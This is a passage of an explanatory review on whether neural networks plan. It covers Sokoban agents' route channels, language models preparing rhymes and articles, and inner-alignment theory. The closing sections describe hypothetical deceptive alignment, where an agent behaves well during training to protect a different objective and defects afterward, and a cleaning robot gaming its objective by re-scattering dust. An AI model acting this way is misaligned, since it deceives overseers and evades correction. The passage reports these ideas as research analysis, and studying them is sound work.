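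| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence of causal use, especially in the third layer. The random edits also made the agent take the long route fairly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid it. The random edits' results had a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points for the agent's route.

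Another experiment used 200 levels with the same kind of trap at the mouth of a corridor. The network fails all of them without extra time. When the researchers added an arrow showing that the agent would later step into the corridor, the network first pushed the nearby box out of the way and could then solve levels it had failed before. Changing a later step had made the network change an earlier one to fit, so it passes the test of working back from the end.

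The agent's arrows have less influence in ordinary hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the network's next action in thousands of positions from such levels. Editing a box's arrow worked for at least one alternative direction in 82.5% of cases, while editing the agent's arrow worked in only 20.7%. The network therefore seems to plan mainly how the boxes will move and to fit the agent's path around that plan.

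Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. As the arrows became easier to read, extra thinking time began to help the network solve more levels. This alone would be weak evidence, since many abilities improve early in training, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

### Routes in the weights

Probes can show what a network represents but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the calculation through the weights of the network from the 2024 study. They could read the plan without probes because single channels store it. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from that square. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels,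 which store the routes of boxes, the agent or both. Another 16 store the next action or the positions of objects, and the remaining 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is finished.

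The network builds a route in four ways:

- Kernels that detect boxes and targets start short pieces of route next to them.
- Extension kernels lengthen each piece by one square at a time. In a "box right" channel, one kernel copies activation to the next square on the right, which extends a route forward from a box. Another copies it to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels link channels for different directions, so a route can turn a corner but tends to go straight.
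- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The extension kernels spread this along the route in the same way as positive activation, so a route that runs into a wall fades from the blocked end back to the last junction.
- Where short-term channels for different directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the others until only the strongest is left. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

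The extension kernels encode where a box will be after each push, so they amount to part of a model of the game. The network learned this from reward alone.

In one large level, a route growing back from the target went straight up, turned at a wall and then hit another wall. Negative activation spread back from that wall and weakened the route, and an alternative with a different turn at the first junction replaced it and connected to the box. When the researchers made the activation at that wall positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to plan through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at points where a route had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activation. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure may be because short-term channels also use negative activation for other purposes,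 such as suppressing rival directions.

The network therefore passes the test of compared alternatives, at least in a basic form. A problem further along a route causes the network to switch to another route, and if the problem is hidden, the network stays on the bad route.

### Two equally good routes, tick by tick

The clearest comparison comes from a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. The table counts ticks from the start of the level, with three ticks per move.

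| Tick | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | Pieces of both routes are visible, and the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active at the box. |
| 3 to 5 | The extension kernels lengthen both routes from both ends, turn them at the corners and stop at the target and the walls. |
| 6 | At the box's square, "down" suppresses "right". |
| 7 and 8 | The extension kernels strengthen the rest of the chosen route, and the other one fades. |

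The network breaks the tie in favor of "down" because that channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel does, not because that route is better. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two channels, both routes stayed active.

The routes grow side by side and their activations compete, as in the network that Jensen and colleagues designed to plan by inference. This doesn't look much like a conventional search program, which examines one position at a time and keeps a score for each. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. They had also found that extra time didn't help most on the levels where a standard search program had to examine the most positions. The later results showed that the activations that store a route also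 determine whether it wins, which explains why a probe for separate scores could fail.

### Erasing plans and stretching them

To test how much the network depends on its stored plans, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. This removes a plan built up over several moves but leaves the channel working. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the second group, still cut it by 41.3%, so most of the difference comes from what the channels store rather than how many were erased.

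Understanding the kernels also let the researchers extend the network's range. The trained network fails on a 40 × 40 version of the large level described above because activation fades as a route gets longer. If each extension kept 90% of the activation, for example, 35% would be left after 10 squares and only 4% after 30. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, so the signal would no longer fade.

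After the researchers scaled up the kernels that maintain and update the network's state, the network solved the 40 × 40 level without further training. Its usual output layer only fits the original board size, so they used a small probe to read off its moves. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the detailed results give 1.2 and show the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4. The loop fits the explanation of how the network drops bad routes, because stronger kernels also make a wrong route harder to erase. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zigzag mazes up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 without scaling.

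Success on this one hand-built level strongly supports the account of the kernels, since there is no obvious reason why a network that had memorised patterns from small boards would improve in this way. It doesn't show that the network can reliably solve large puzzles.

### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They contrast it with the transformers that fit lines by gradient descent. Those transformers optimize a description of their data but don't act, while the Sokoban network chooses actions by building and comparing routes. The harder part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition is that an optimizer must explicitly represent the objective it searches by.

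The researchers' candidate for this objective is the activation in the path channels. They compare it to a Q function, which estimates how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation. Both spread along the routes, and the network chooses the route with the stronger activation. A true Q function for this task would also fall with every extra step, because their version of the game deducts 0.1 from the reward for each step, but the path channels don't include this penalty.

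The network normally takes short routes because its extension kernels grow every route at about the same speed, so a short one connects box and target first. To separate length from speed, the researchers set the network's starting state to contain two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both had two squares left to fill in, the network selected the longer route, which connected with higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it selected the shorter. The network therefore selects a route that connects early and strongly, without measuring its length.

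The researchers describe this as a benign difference between the network's values and its training reward. The difference is small, since six extra pushes reduce the reward by 0.6 and finishing the level adds 10. It is less clear that the network values something different. A person who always takes the first route they find on a map may still want to arrive early, and choose that way because it is quick and usually works. The experiment shows that the network's rule for choosing routes is imperfect. To call that rule an objective, we would need some reason to think that the network is trying to connect routes early, and isn't just built so that routes that connect early get chosen.

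Getting boxes to targets is a better candidate for the network's objective. All the planning serves this end, and the network even connects boxes to targets in levels where the agent is missing. But no one has shown that the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it. The network has channels that mark where the targets are, but these record facts about the level, so editing them would change its representation of the board rather than its goal. To test whether the goal is separate, researchers could change the kernels that start routes at targets so that the routes start at another kind of square, such as one marked in a new colour. If the network then planned good routes to those squares in many different levels, its goal would be a replaceable part. If this required altering many other kernels as well, the goal would be spread throughout the planner.

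The network also outputs an estimate of its future reward. Training uses this estimate to judge actions, but the network doesn't use it to choose moves, even though it might look like a more obvious objective. The researchers suspect that the estimate mostly depends on how many squares are active in the path channels. If so, the network derives the estimate from its plan rather than using it to choose the plan.

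The evidence for planning is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a mesa-objective. The network is a mesa-optimizer if a built-in tendency to connect boxes to targets counts as an explicitly represented objective. On a stricter reading of the definition, it is a learned planner, and nobody has yet located its goal.

### How much depends on the grid

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. Most of the four also had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The main network had this pattern after 19 million of its 2 billion training steps.

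But the design suits Sokoban unusually well. Every square on the board has its own place in the network's state, and a push moves a box by one square, which is as far as a 3 × 3 kernel can carry information. Sokoban also has obvious places to start a route from both ends. In Guez and colleagues' comparison, a recurrent network without the grid layout solved only 74% of levels, while a ResNet, which has a grid but no memory between moves, solved 96%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve when given extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet too, along with preliminary results from a version of Pac-Man, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that fewer of their 2024 results held for a ResNet.

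The researchers can't fully explain even the network they understand best. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and they don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can also change which plan the network selects, for no apparent reason.

It is also unclear how much the reward training matters. Guez and colleagues trained networks of the same design to predict an expert player's moves, and the version with more layers and ticks again did better on new levels. They did not look for plans inside these networks. Finding the same path channels there would be direct evidence that a network can learn to plan by learning to predict a planner's moves.

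Finding a plan would be harder in a network that reads text. In the Sokoban network, researchers expected information about a square to be stored at that square, and a plan was a visible line across the board. Text has no such layout, so researchers have to work out where a language model might keep a plan before they can test what the plan does.

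## How language models prepare for later words

Researchers studying the Sokoban network knew to look for a route on the squares it crossed. In a language model, any earlier position might hold information about a later word. That information could be a plan, a by-product of predicting the next word, or something the model holds but never uses. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by changing how models train, reading their activations and altering those activations.

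### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why activations at one position might help at later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useful only at later positions. With breadcrumbs, the model computes what it needs to predict the next token, and the same information is also useful at later positions. In the earlier example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model that works out *Austin* at the word "Texas" is pre-caching, because *Austin* doesn't help it predict "is". If the model only registers at "Texas" that the sentence is about a state, because this helps it predict "is", and works out *Austin* from that one step later, it is following breadcrumbs.

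Ordinary training encourages both. Let ℓⱼ be the error in the prediction at position j, and let θᵢ be the weights as the network uses them at position i. Training changes the weights in proportion to

sum over i of [ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + sum over j > i of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ ].

The first term of the training signal improves the prediction at position i. The second makes the activations at position i more useful to later positions, and it is the only term that rewards pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed the second term, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read activations from earlier positions, but its training never shaped those activations for later use. The resulting rise in error, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

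One experiment uses a task that rewards preparing for later outputs. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the network should output x. If it is on, the network should output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10x) when a number arrives doesn't help with the output at that position, but it saves the network from having to compute ten sines at once later.

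With the switch on 30% of the time, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26. The difference remained when the switch was on only 1% of the time (0.096 against 1.10). In that case the network has no use for about 90% of the sines (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but it computed them anyway. Linear probes found sin(10x) in the first layer at the position where x arrived. A linear probe can't compute a sine from x, so the network must have computed it.

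Ordinary text gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million short passages. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version given only the current token had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training kept 94% of the reduction in loss that comes from context (1.93 of 2.05). The researchers also trained a model to predict only the next token, using the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help later predictions.

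Wu and colleagues then continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without the second term. The gap between the two versions grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. These models had already been trained normally, so the gap may partly measure how hard it is to unlearn pre-caching, but that would still suggest that the larger models had more of it to unlearn.

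A model can pre-cache without planning. The network that stores sines, for example, prepares for a later calculation but has no choice to make. A model can also plan without pre-caching. When it works out *accountant* to choose between "a" and "an", the noun helps predict the very next token, so even myopic training would favour computing it. But if a model works out a rhyme at the start of a line and doesn't use it until the last word, it must be pre-caching.

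### Reading future text from activations

Hanna and Ameisen discuss three studies that used probes or similar methods to predict what comes further ahead in a text. Pal and colleagues' *Future Lens* (2023) recovered later tokens from a single activation vector. Pochinkov's *ParaScopes* (2025) tried to decode the topic of a new paragraph from a model's activations just before it. Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to write stories and trained probes to predict properties of each story from the activations at the prompt. Both Pochinkov and Dong's group treated successful probing as evidence of planning, but Pal's group made no such claim.

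Hanna and Ameisen don't accept that being able to read later text from a model's activations proves the model planned it. They ran a version of Dong and colleagues' experiment, in which they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They used a small neural network to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The predictions were fairly good for Llama-3-8B, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 over four common animals. The scores were close to 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models and below 0.5 for the others.

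The researchers then took two prompts that led to different animals and copied the activations at the last token of one prompt into the other, at every layer. If those activations had determined the choice of animal, the model should have written about the animal from the prompt they were copied from. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

This is good evidence that the information the probe reads does not determine the animal. A forest setting makes a fox more likely than a whale, so the activations can carry information about the animal before the model has selected one. The experiment doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, because the model still had access to the rest of the original prompt. But the sentences gave little sign of one. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

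### A rabbit at the line break

A couplet is a better test, because a writer who has a rhyme in mind may need to prepare for it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and that the Anthropic team found features representing *rabbit* at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

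When the team suppressed these features, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The words in the middle changed too, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit". A comparison with "like" suits a rabbit but not a habit, so the model seems to have used the rhyme to choose the words that led up to it. When the team inserted a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", the model ended the line with that word.

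These interventions pass the test of causal use, and the change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" passes the test of working back from the end. They also show that the model had another rhyme available when the first was removed, but not that it had compared the two lines.

Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one model, and that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment because the model's weights are private. The method also needs a transcoder that is more complex and takes more computation than Hanna and Ameisen's. Later work has therefore turned to models with public weights, and mostly to methods that need less computation.

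### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with the shortest possible plan, which is choosing "a" or "an" to fit the next word. Their main task had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for a noun that takes "an". All the models usually chose "a" when it was correct, which is easy because "a" is much more common. The two smallest models chose "a" every time. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

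The researchers then looked for planning features, which are active just before the article and represent the coming noun. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an" but hardly affected "a". Multiplying them by five in cases the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, and again did almost nothing for "a". This pattern makes sense if the models produce "a" by default and use the coming noun only to switch to "an".

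The boost also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often chose the wrong article. They seem to make this mistake because too few planning features activate in the first place. Far fewer were active when these models chose the wrong article than when they chose the right one. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases.

When the researchers froze all the other features to isolate the noun's direct effect on the article, boosting the noun features hurt about as often as it helped. When they boosted these features while the models continued unrelated stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. So the noun features don't automatically produce an article, and the model seems to need a further step that connects the noun to the grammar of the sentence.

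The same method worked for "is" and "are" in sentences about how many animals remain. Small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they had done the arithmetic but had not planned ahead by using the number to choose the verb. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose the right verb.

Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model chose "la" correctly in more than 60% of cases, and the researchers found few planning features to alter. Chinese has measure words, which come before a noun and depend on it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test of only ten sentences, swapping one noun's features with another's produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, and the effect was about half as large when the researchers froze the other features.

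The models therefore show this kind of planning on some tasks but not others. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have no single planning mechanism and learn to prepare for a later word where doing so is common and useful enough in training.

### Couplets that end with a lookup

The same models did much worse on couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound.

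The feature graphs suggest that the models write most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end of the line, features that represent an approaching line end become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line and bring its sound forward, and the model then produces a word with that sound. Boosting these features at the start of the second line made most models rhyme more than two tokens too early, and sometimes keep rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing them reduced rhyming to below 20% in couplets that the models had previously rhymed every time.

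A model that works like this can look up the sound from the previous line when it reaches the last word, so it doesn't need a plan at the line break.

To test for a plan, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new sound about 40% of the time, a fair result given that they rhyme only 60% of the time without interference. The features for the sound therefore control the rhyme.

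The words in the middle of the line changed too, and in the larger models they changed by more than random sampling would explain. To test whether these changes helped prepare for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new sound. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases. Without steering, it still finished the altered lines with the original rhyme about 60% of the time.

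The models showed a few signs of shorter plans. Some feature graphs contained a feature for a word, such as *night*, that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting such features in children's stories sometimes led to phrases that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even with the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs made sense and contained both the word and earlier phrasing adapted to it.

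### Finishing a line without its partner

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over 85 opening lines of each kind and computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing").

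They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line. In most of the models, the second line then ended in "-ight" about as often as it normally rhymed with the first line. In one example, Gemma-2-9B wrote about a bird "soaring above where true joy will sing" before steering and "soaring above bathed in a golden light" after it.

To test whether the middle of the second line prepares for the rhyme, researchers removed the first line and the second line's last word, then had each model complete the rest. Without the first line, only the remaining words could favour a particular sound. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme nearly as often as normal lines led to theirs.

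This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's result, and the choice of models can't explain the difference, because both teams tested Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new sound while it finished the line, and strong steering could hide a small advantage of one line over another. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the line itself, so their test can detect weaker preparation. Their steering was probably also more complete. Qwen-3 represents a sound such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search found only some of these features, whereas Maar and colleagues' average over many lines picks up whatever differs between the two sets of lines.

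But a more sensitive test can also detect things other than planning. An opening line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness, and a second line on that subject may naturally end in "light". The steering vector could carry some of this subject matter along with the sound. Balanced sets of opening lines reduce the problem but can't remove it.

The preparation could also be very short. In "bathed in a golden light", the word "golden" does the most to prepare for "light", and the model may have chosen it just before the end. In the four couplets they examined, Maar and colleagues traced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in Gemma-2-9B to two attention heads. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect the choice of word only in a few places, usually late in the line. This fits fairly well with the late lookup that Hanna and Ameisen found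 in Qwen-3. Together, the two studies suggest that most of these models prepare for a rhyme over the last few words rather than the whole line.

### The last word or the line break

Where an intervention works also affects what it shows. Suppose researchers replace a model's activations for "fright", the last word of the first line, with those for "fear", and the second line then rhymes with "fear". The model may have planned the new rhyme, but the result doesn't establish this, because the model could also have used the changed activations only when it reached the end of the second line.

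The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own. If changing the activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position and used it from there. Ma and Rui made this comparison in Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes on the models' own couplets to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens after the line break on average.

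In the largest model of each family, the probes were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the new line. If the models were just accumulating information, probes at the later position should have been at least as accurate. There was no clear difference in Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In Gemma-3, the difference rose from 11 percentage points with 1 billion parameters to 38 with 27 billion.

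The interventions gave very different results. The table shows how often the second line used the new rhyme across five pairs of prompts when the researchers replaced the activations at one position in all layers at once.

| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

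Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Replacing one layer at a time showed at which layers the information reached that position. Changes at the last word worked well in the early layers, then lost most of their effect around layer 30. At about the same depth, changes at the line break began to work, and they redirected 63% of the rhymes at layer 33. That figure is uncertain because it ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs, but the shift from the last word to the line break appeared in all five.

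Attention heads have to carry the information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked the heads in the relevant layers by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Replacing the output of any single head, or of the top three together, did nothing, but replacing the top five redirected 46% of the rhymes. In a stricter test, they changed only the last word, recorded what the five heads passed on as a result, and inserted just that into a normal run. This redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The heads may compensate for one another, which would explain why no single one seemed to matter.

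Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B, which matches Ma and Rui's result, and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when the model has no rhyme left to prepare. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B isn't active at the line break.

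Even Gemma-3-27B can evidently use either the line break or the last word to prepare for a rhyme. The model still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well when Maar and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to either one alone, but performance collapsed when they blocked both.

### Why models differ

Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models were better at preparing for later words, and that the ability to represent a coming word appeared in smaller models than the ability to adapt the words leading up to it. In Maar and colleagues' tests, larger models generally scored higher, as did models with further training to follow instructions. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, that further training improved the choice between "is" and "are", but models without it were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an".

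But size doesn't predict where a model stores the rhyme. Gemma-2-9B uses the line break, and Llama-3.1-70B, nearly eight times as large, does not. The way models split text might also matter. Gemma-3 treats a comma and the following line break as two tokens, while Qwen-3 and Llama-3 merge them into one. This can't be the whole explanation either, since the smaller Gemma-3 models split text the same way and don't use the line break. Ma and Rui leave open what makes Gemma-3-27B different.

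The models also differ in what they prepare. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for a particular word, while the open models seem mostly to prepare a sound. Maar and colleagues steered models at the line break to make a line end in "light" rather than "night", or the reverse. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. Many words share a sound, so a model that prepares only a sound has less need to adapt the words that come before it.

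Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning develops late because a model has to work out the later word and also learn, separately for each kind of sentence, how to prepare for it. Models probably learn simpler ways to reduce training error first. Ordinary training also weakens the incentive to plan, because teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning on a model's own text might strengthen that incentive, since the model has to continue from its own poor word choices. If so, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning could plan further ahead than these open models, which are also far less capable than today's leading systems.

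### What a rhyme leaves untested

A model can pass all of these tests by forecasting well. Suppose that a forecaster expects the carrot couplet to end in "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and in "habit" with probability 0.4. After "His hunger was", the next word is "like" half the time if the line ends in "rabbit", but only 10% of the time if it ends in "habit". The forecast for "like" is then

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

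If someone removes "rabbit" from the forecaster's expectations, the probability of "like" falls to 0.1 and the line will probably continue differently, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecaster treats the ending as a hidden fact about the text and works back from it, as the observer in the maze did with the newspaper.

A forecaster and a writer with a fixed plan should respond differently to an unexpected word. After "like" appears, the forecaster raises its probability for "rabbit" to 0.30/0.34 = 0.88. If someone inserts "a powerful" instead, the forecaster should expect "habit", while a writer who had planned to use "rabbit" would try to steer the text back to that word.

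Two of the experiments come close to this test. When Hanna and Ameisen forced the wrong article on Qwen-3 models, the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases, even though it no longer fitted. That looks like commitment, but it could also be weak grammar. When they forced the wrong verb, the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to match, as a forecaster would. After "there is", for example, they tended to write that one animal was left even when the correct answer was higher.

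Gemma-3-27B did the opposite on a similar task. Maar and colleagues asked it how many keys were left after someone with seven keys lost four. When they wrote "is" for the model, it never answered "1". When they steered it at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. The steering must therefore have changed the number as well as the verb. But this example was unusually favourable. Overall, steering changed the number from 3 to 1 in only 9% of cases.

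None of these experiments tests whether a model compares alternatives. Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to "habit" when "rabbit" was removed, but removing the most likely word from any forecast would leave the second most likely word in its place. To test for a comparison, researchers could find a couplet for which a model represents two specific rhymes, then change how good one of the resulting lines would be without changing how well it rhymes. For example, an earlier line could mention that the hungry character is a horse, which would spoil a line that likens him to a rabbit. If the model switched to "habit" at the line break, researchers would still have to show that it had represented the spoiled line and rejected it, and had not just learned that rabbits are less likely in poems about horses.

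Rhymes also can't show whether a model has its own standard for choosing endings. In these experiments, the instruction to write a rhyming couplet and the first line already set the standard, so a good writer would choose a rhyme and a good forecaster would expect one. A model with its own standard would have to favour some kind of ending even where the text gives no reason to expect it, and adapt its earlier words to reach it.

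## What the distinction changes for inner alignment

A model with its own standard for ending a couplet could do little harm with it. The worry is about more capable systems that choose their actions by a standard their developers didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues set out the argument for this worry in four steps:

1. If the tasks are varied enough, training tends to produce a model that searches for good actions, and a search needs an objective to rank them by.
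2. Training selects models by their outputs, so it settles the objective only as far as it affects outputs on the training data.
3. In new situations, the model may stay competent while pursuing something other than what it was trained on.
4. A model that plans about its own training may behave well in order to keep its objective, and stop when it no longer has to.

A model is inner aligned if it pursues the objective it was trained on. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the developers want. Steps 2 to 4 describe failures of inner alignment, which can happen even if the training objective is perfect.

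The first step rests partly on a simple model of where the work gets done. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, and each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Suppose that training supplies P bits and has to prepare for N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits every time the model runs, and divide the rest among the N situations. The best x maximises

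(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, if P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best search contributes 1 bit when there are two kinds of situation, and the total per situation rises only from 5,000 to 5,000.5. With 100 kinds, the best search contributes 50 bits, and the total rises from 100 to 125. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the model makes questionable assumptions. They also argue that training tends to favour compact policies, and that a general path-finding method has a shorter description than the list of turns for one long maze.

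### Red doors and dusty floors

An agent that learns to navigate mazes illustrates the second and third steps. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so training can't favour one over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent whose objective is to reach a door will find a blue one, while an agent whose objective is to reach something red may navigate just as skilfully to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the first agent robustly aligned and the second pseudo-aligned, because the second agent's objective agrees with the training objective only on the training data.

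Sometimes the data could in principle show what the reward depends on, but training still doesn't determine which goal the agent learns. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows this, but an agent that values button presses will press the button just as often as one that values light, so it scores just as well.

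Neither step requires planning. The maze agent could reach red objects through a habit of turning towards anything red. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two real cases. A game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a network for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. The X-ray network doesn't choose between actions, so its failure is purely one of inference.

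Planning changes what a wrong objective can lead to. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. With only the habits it learned in training, the robot would go on sweeping, but if it could plan, it could work out that scattering the dust again would give it another dusty floor to sweep. Better inference can also trigger a failure. Another of their robots has the objective of reducing the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well while its model of the world wrongly represents the dirt it collects as destroyed, but stops cleaning well once that error is corrected.

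### Good behaviour as a means to something else

The fourth step is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent moves around a small grid for five episodes. Its developers reward it for reaching corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The developers adjust the agent after each of the first two episodes only, and if it has gone to B, the adjustment makes A its objective. An agent that goes straight to B therefore gets there once, while one that goes to A twice keeps its objective and then reaches B three times. If training covered four of the five episodes, each strategy would reach B only once.

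Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The agent's objective must extend beyond the next training update, the agent must know roughly what training is selecting for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A model can meet the second condition through inference alone. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might receive data about current AI methods and infer from it how its own developers trained it. But to act on this knowledge, it has to compare possible actions by their consequences.

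| Step | Does it require planning? |
|---|---|
| Training produces a search with its own objective | Yes, or at least a search |
| The training data leave the objective open | No |
| Competence carries over and the objective diverges | No, though planning can find new ways to pursue the wrong objective |
| The model behaves well to protect its objective | Yes, except by coincidence |

A network that doesn't plan could have a fixed habit of behaving well in training and badly elsewhere, but this would be a coincidence. Training would neither remove this habit nor favour it, just as it wouldn't favour a habit of crashing once training ended. Planning makes the pattern less of a coincidence, because a single objective explains both the good behaviour and the later change.

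Hubinger and colleagues describe three possible outcomes of long training. The training objective could become the model's own objective. The model could learn what the training objective is and satisfy it only to protect a different one. Or the model could aim to satisfy whatever it believes the training objective is, much as the observer in the maze planned by a standard inferred from the walker. They thought the third outcome unlikely because a model would first need a good idea of the training objective, and by then it may already be deceptive. This argument is weaker for language models, because predicting text teaches them a lot about what people want before reinforcement learning gives them much reason to protect an objective.

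### Whether goals need search

The first step depends on a link between search and coherent goals that Hubinger and colleagues assumed but did not establish. They wrote that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

A model probably doesn't need search to be pseudo-aligned. A control system can pursue a goal by repeatedly reducing the difference between how things are and how they should be, as a thermostat does. A maze agent could reach red objects this way, by always taking a step that shortens the path to the nearest one. It would be pseudo-aligned without ever comparing two routes. Finding search in a model also doesn't establish what its objective is. The Sokoban network compares routes, but nobody has located a goal in it that is separate from its planning machinery.

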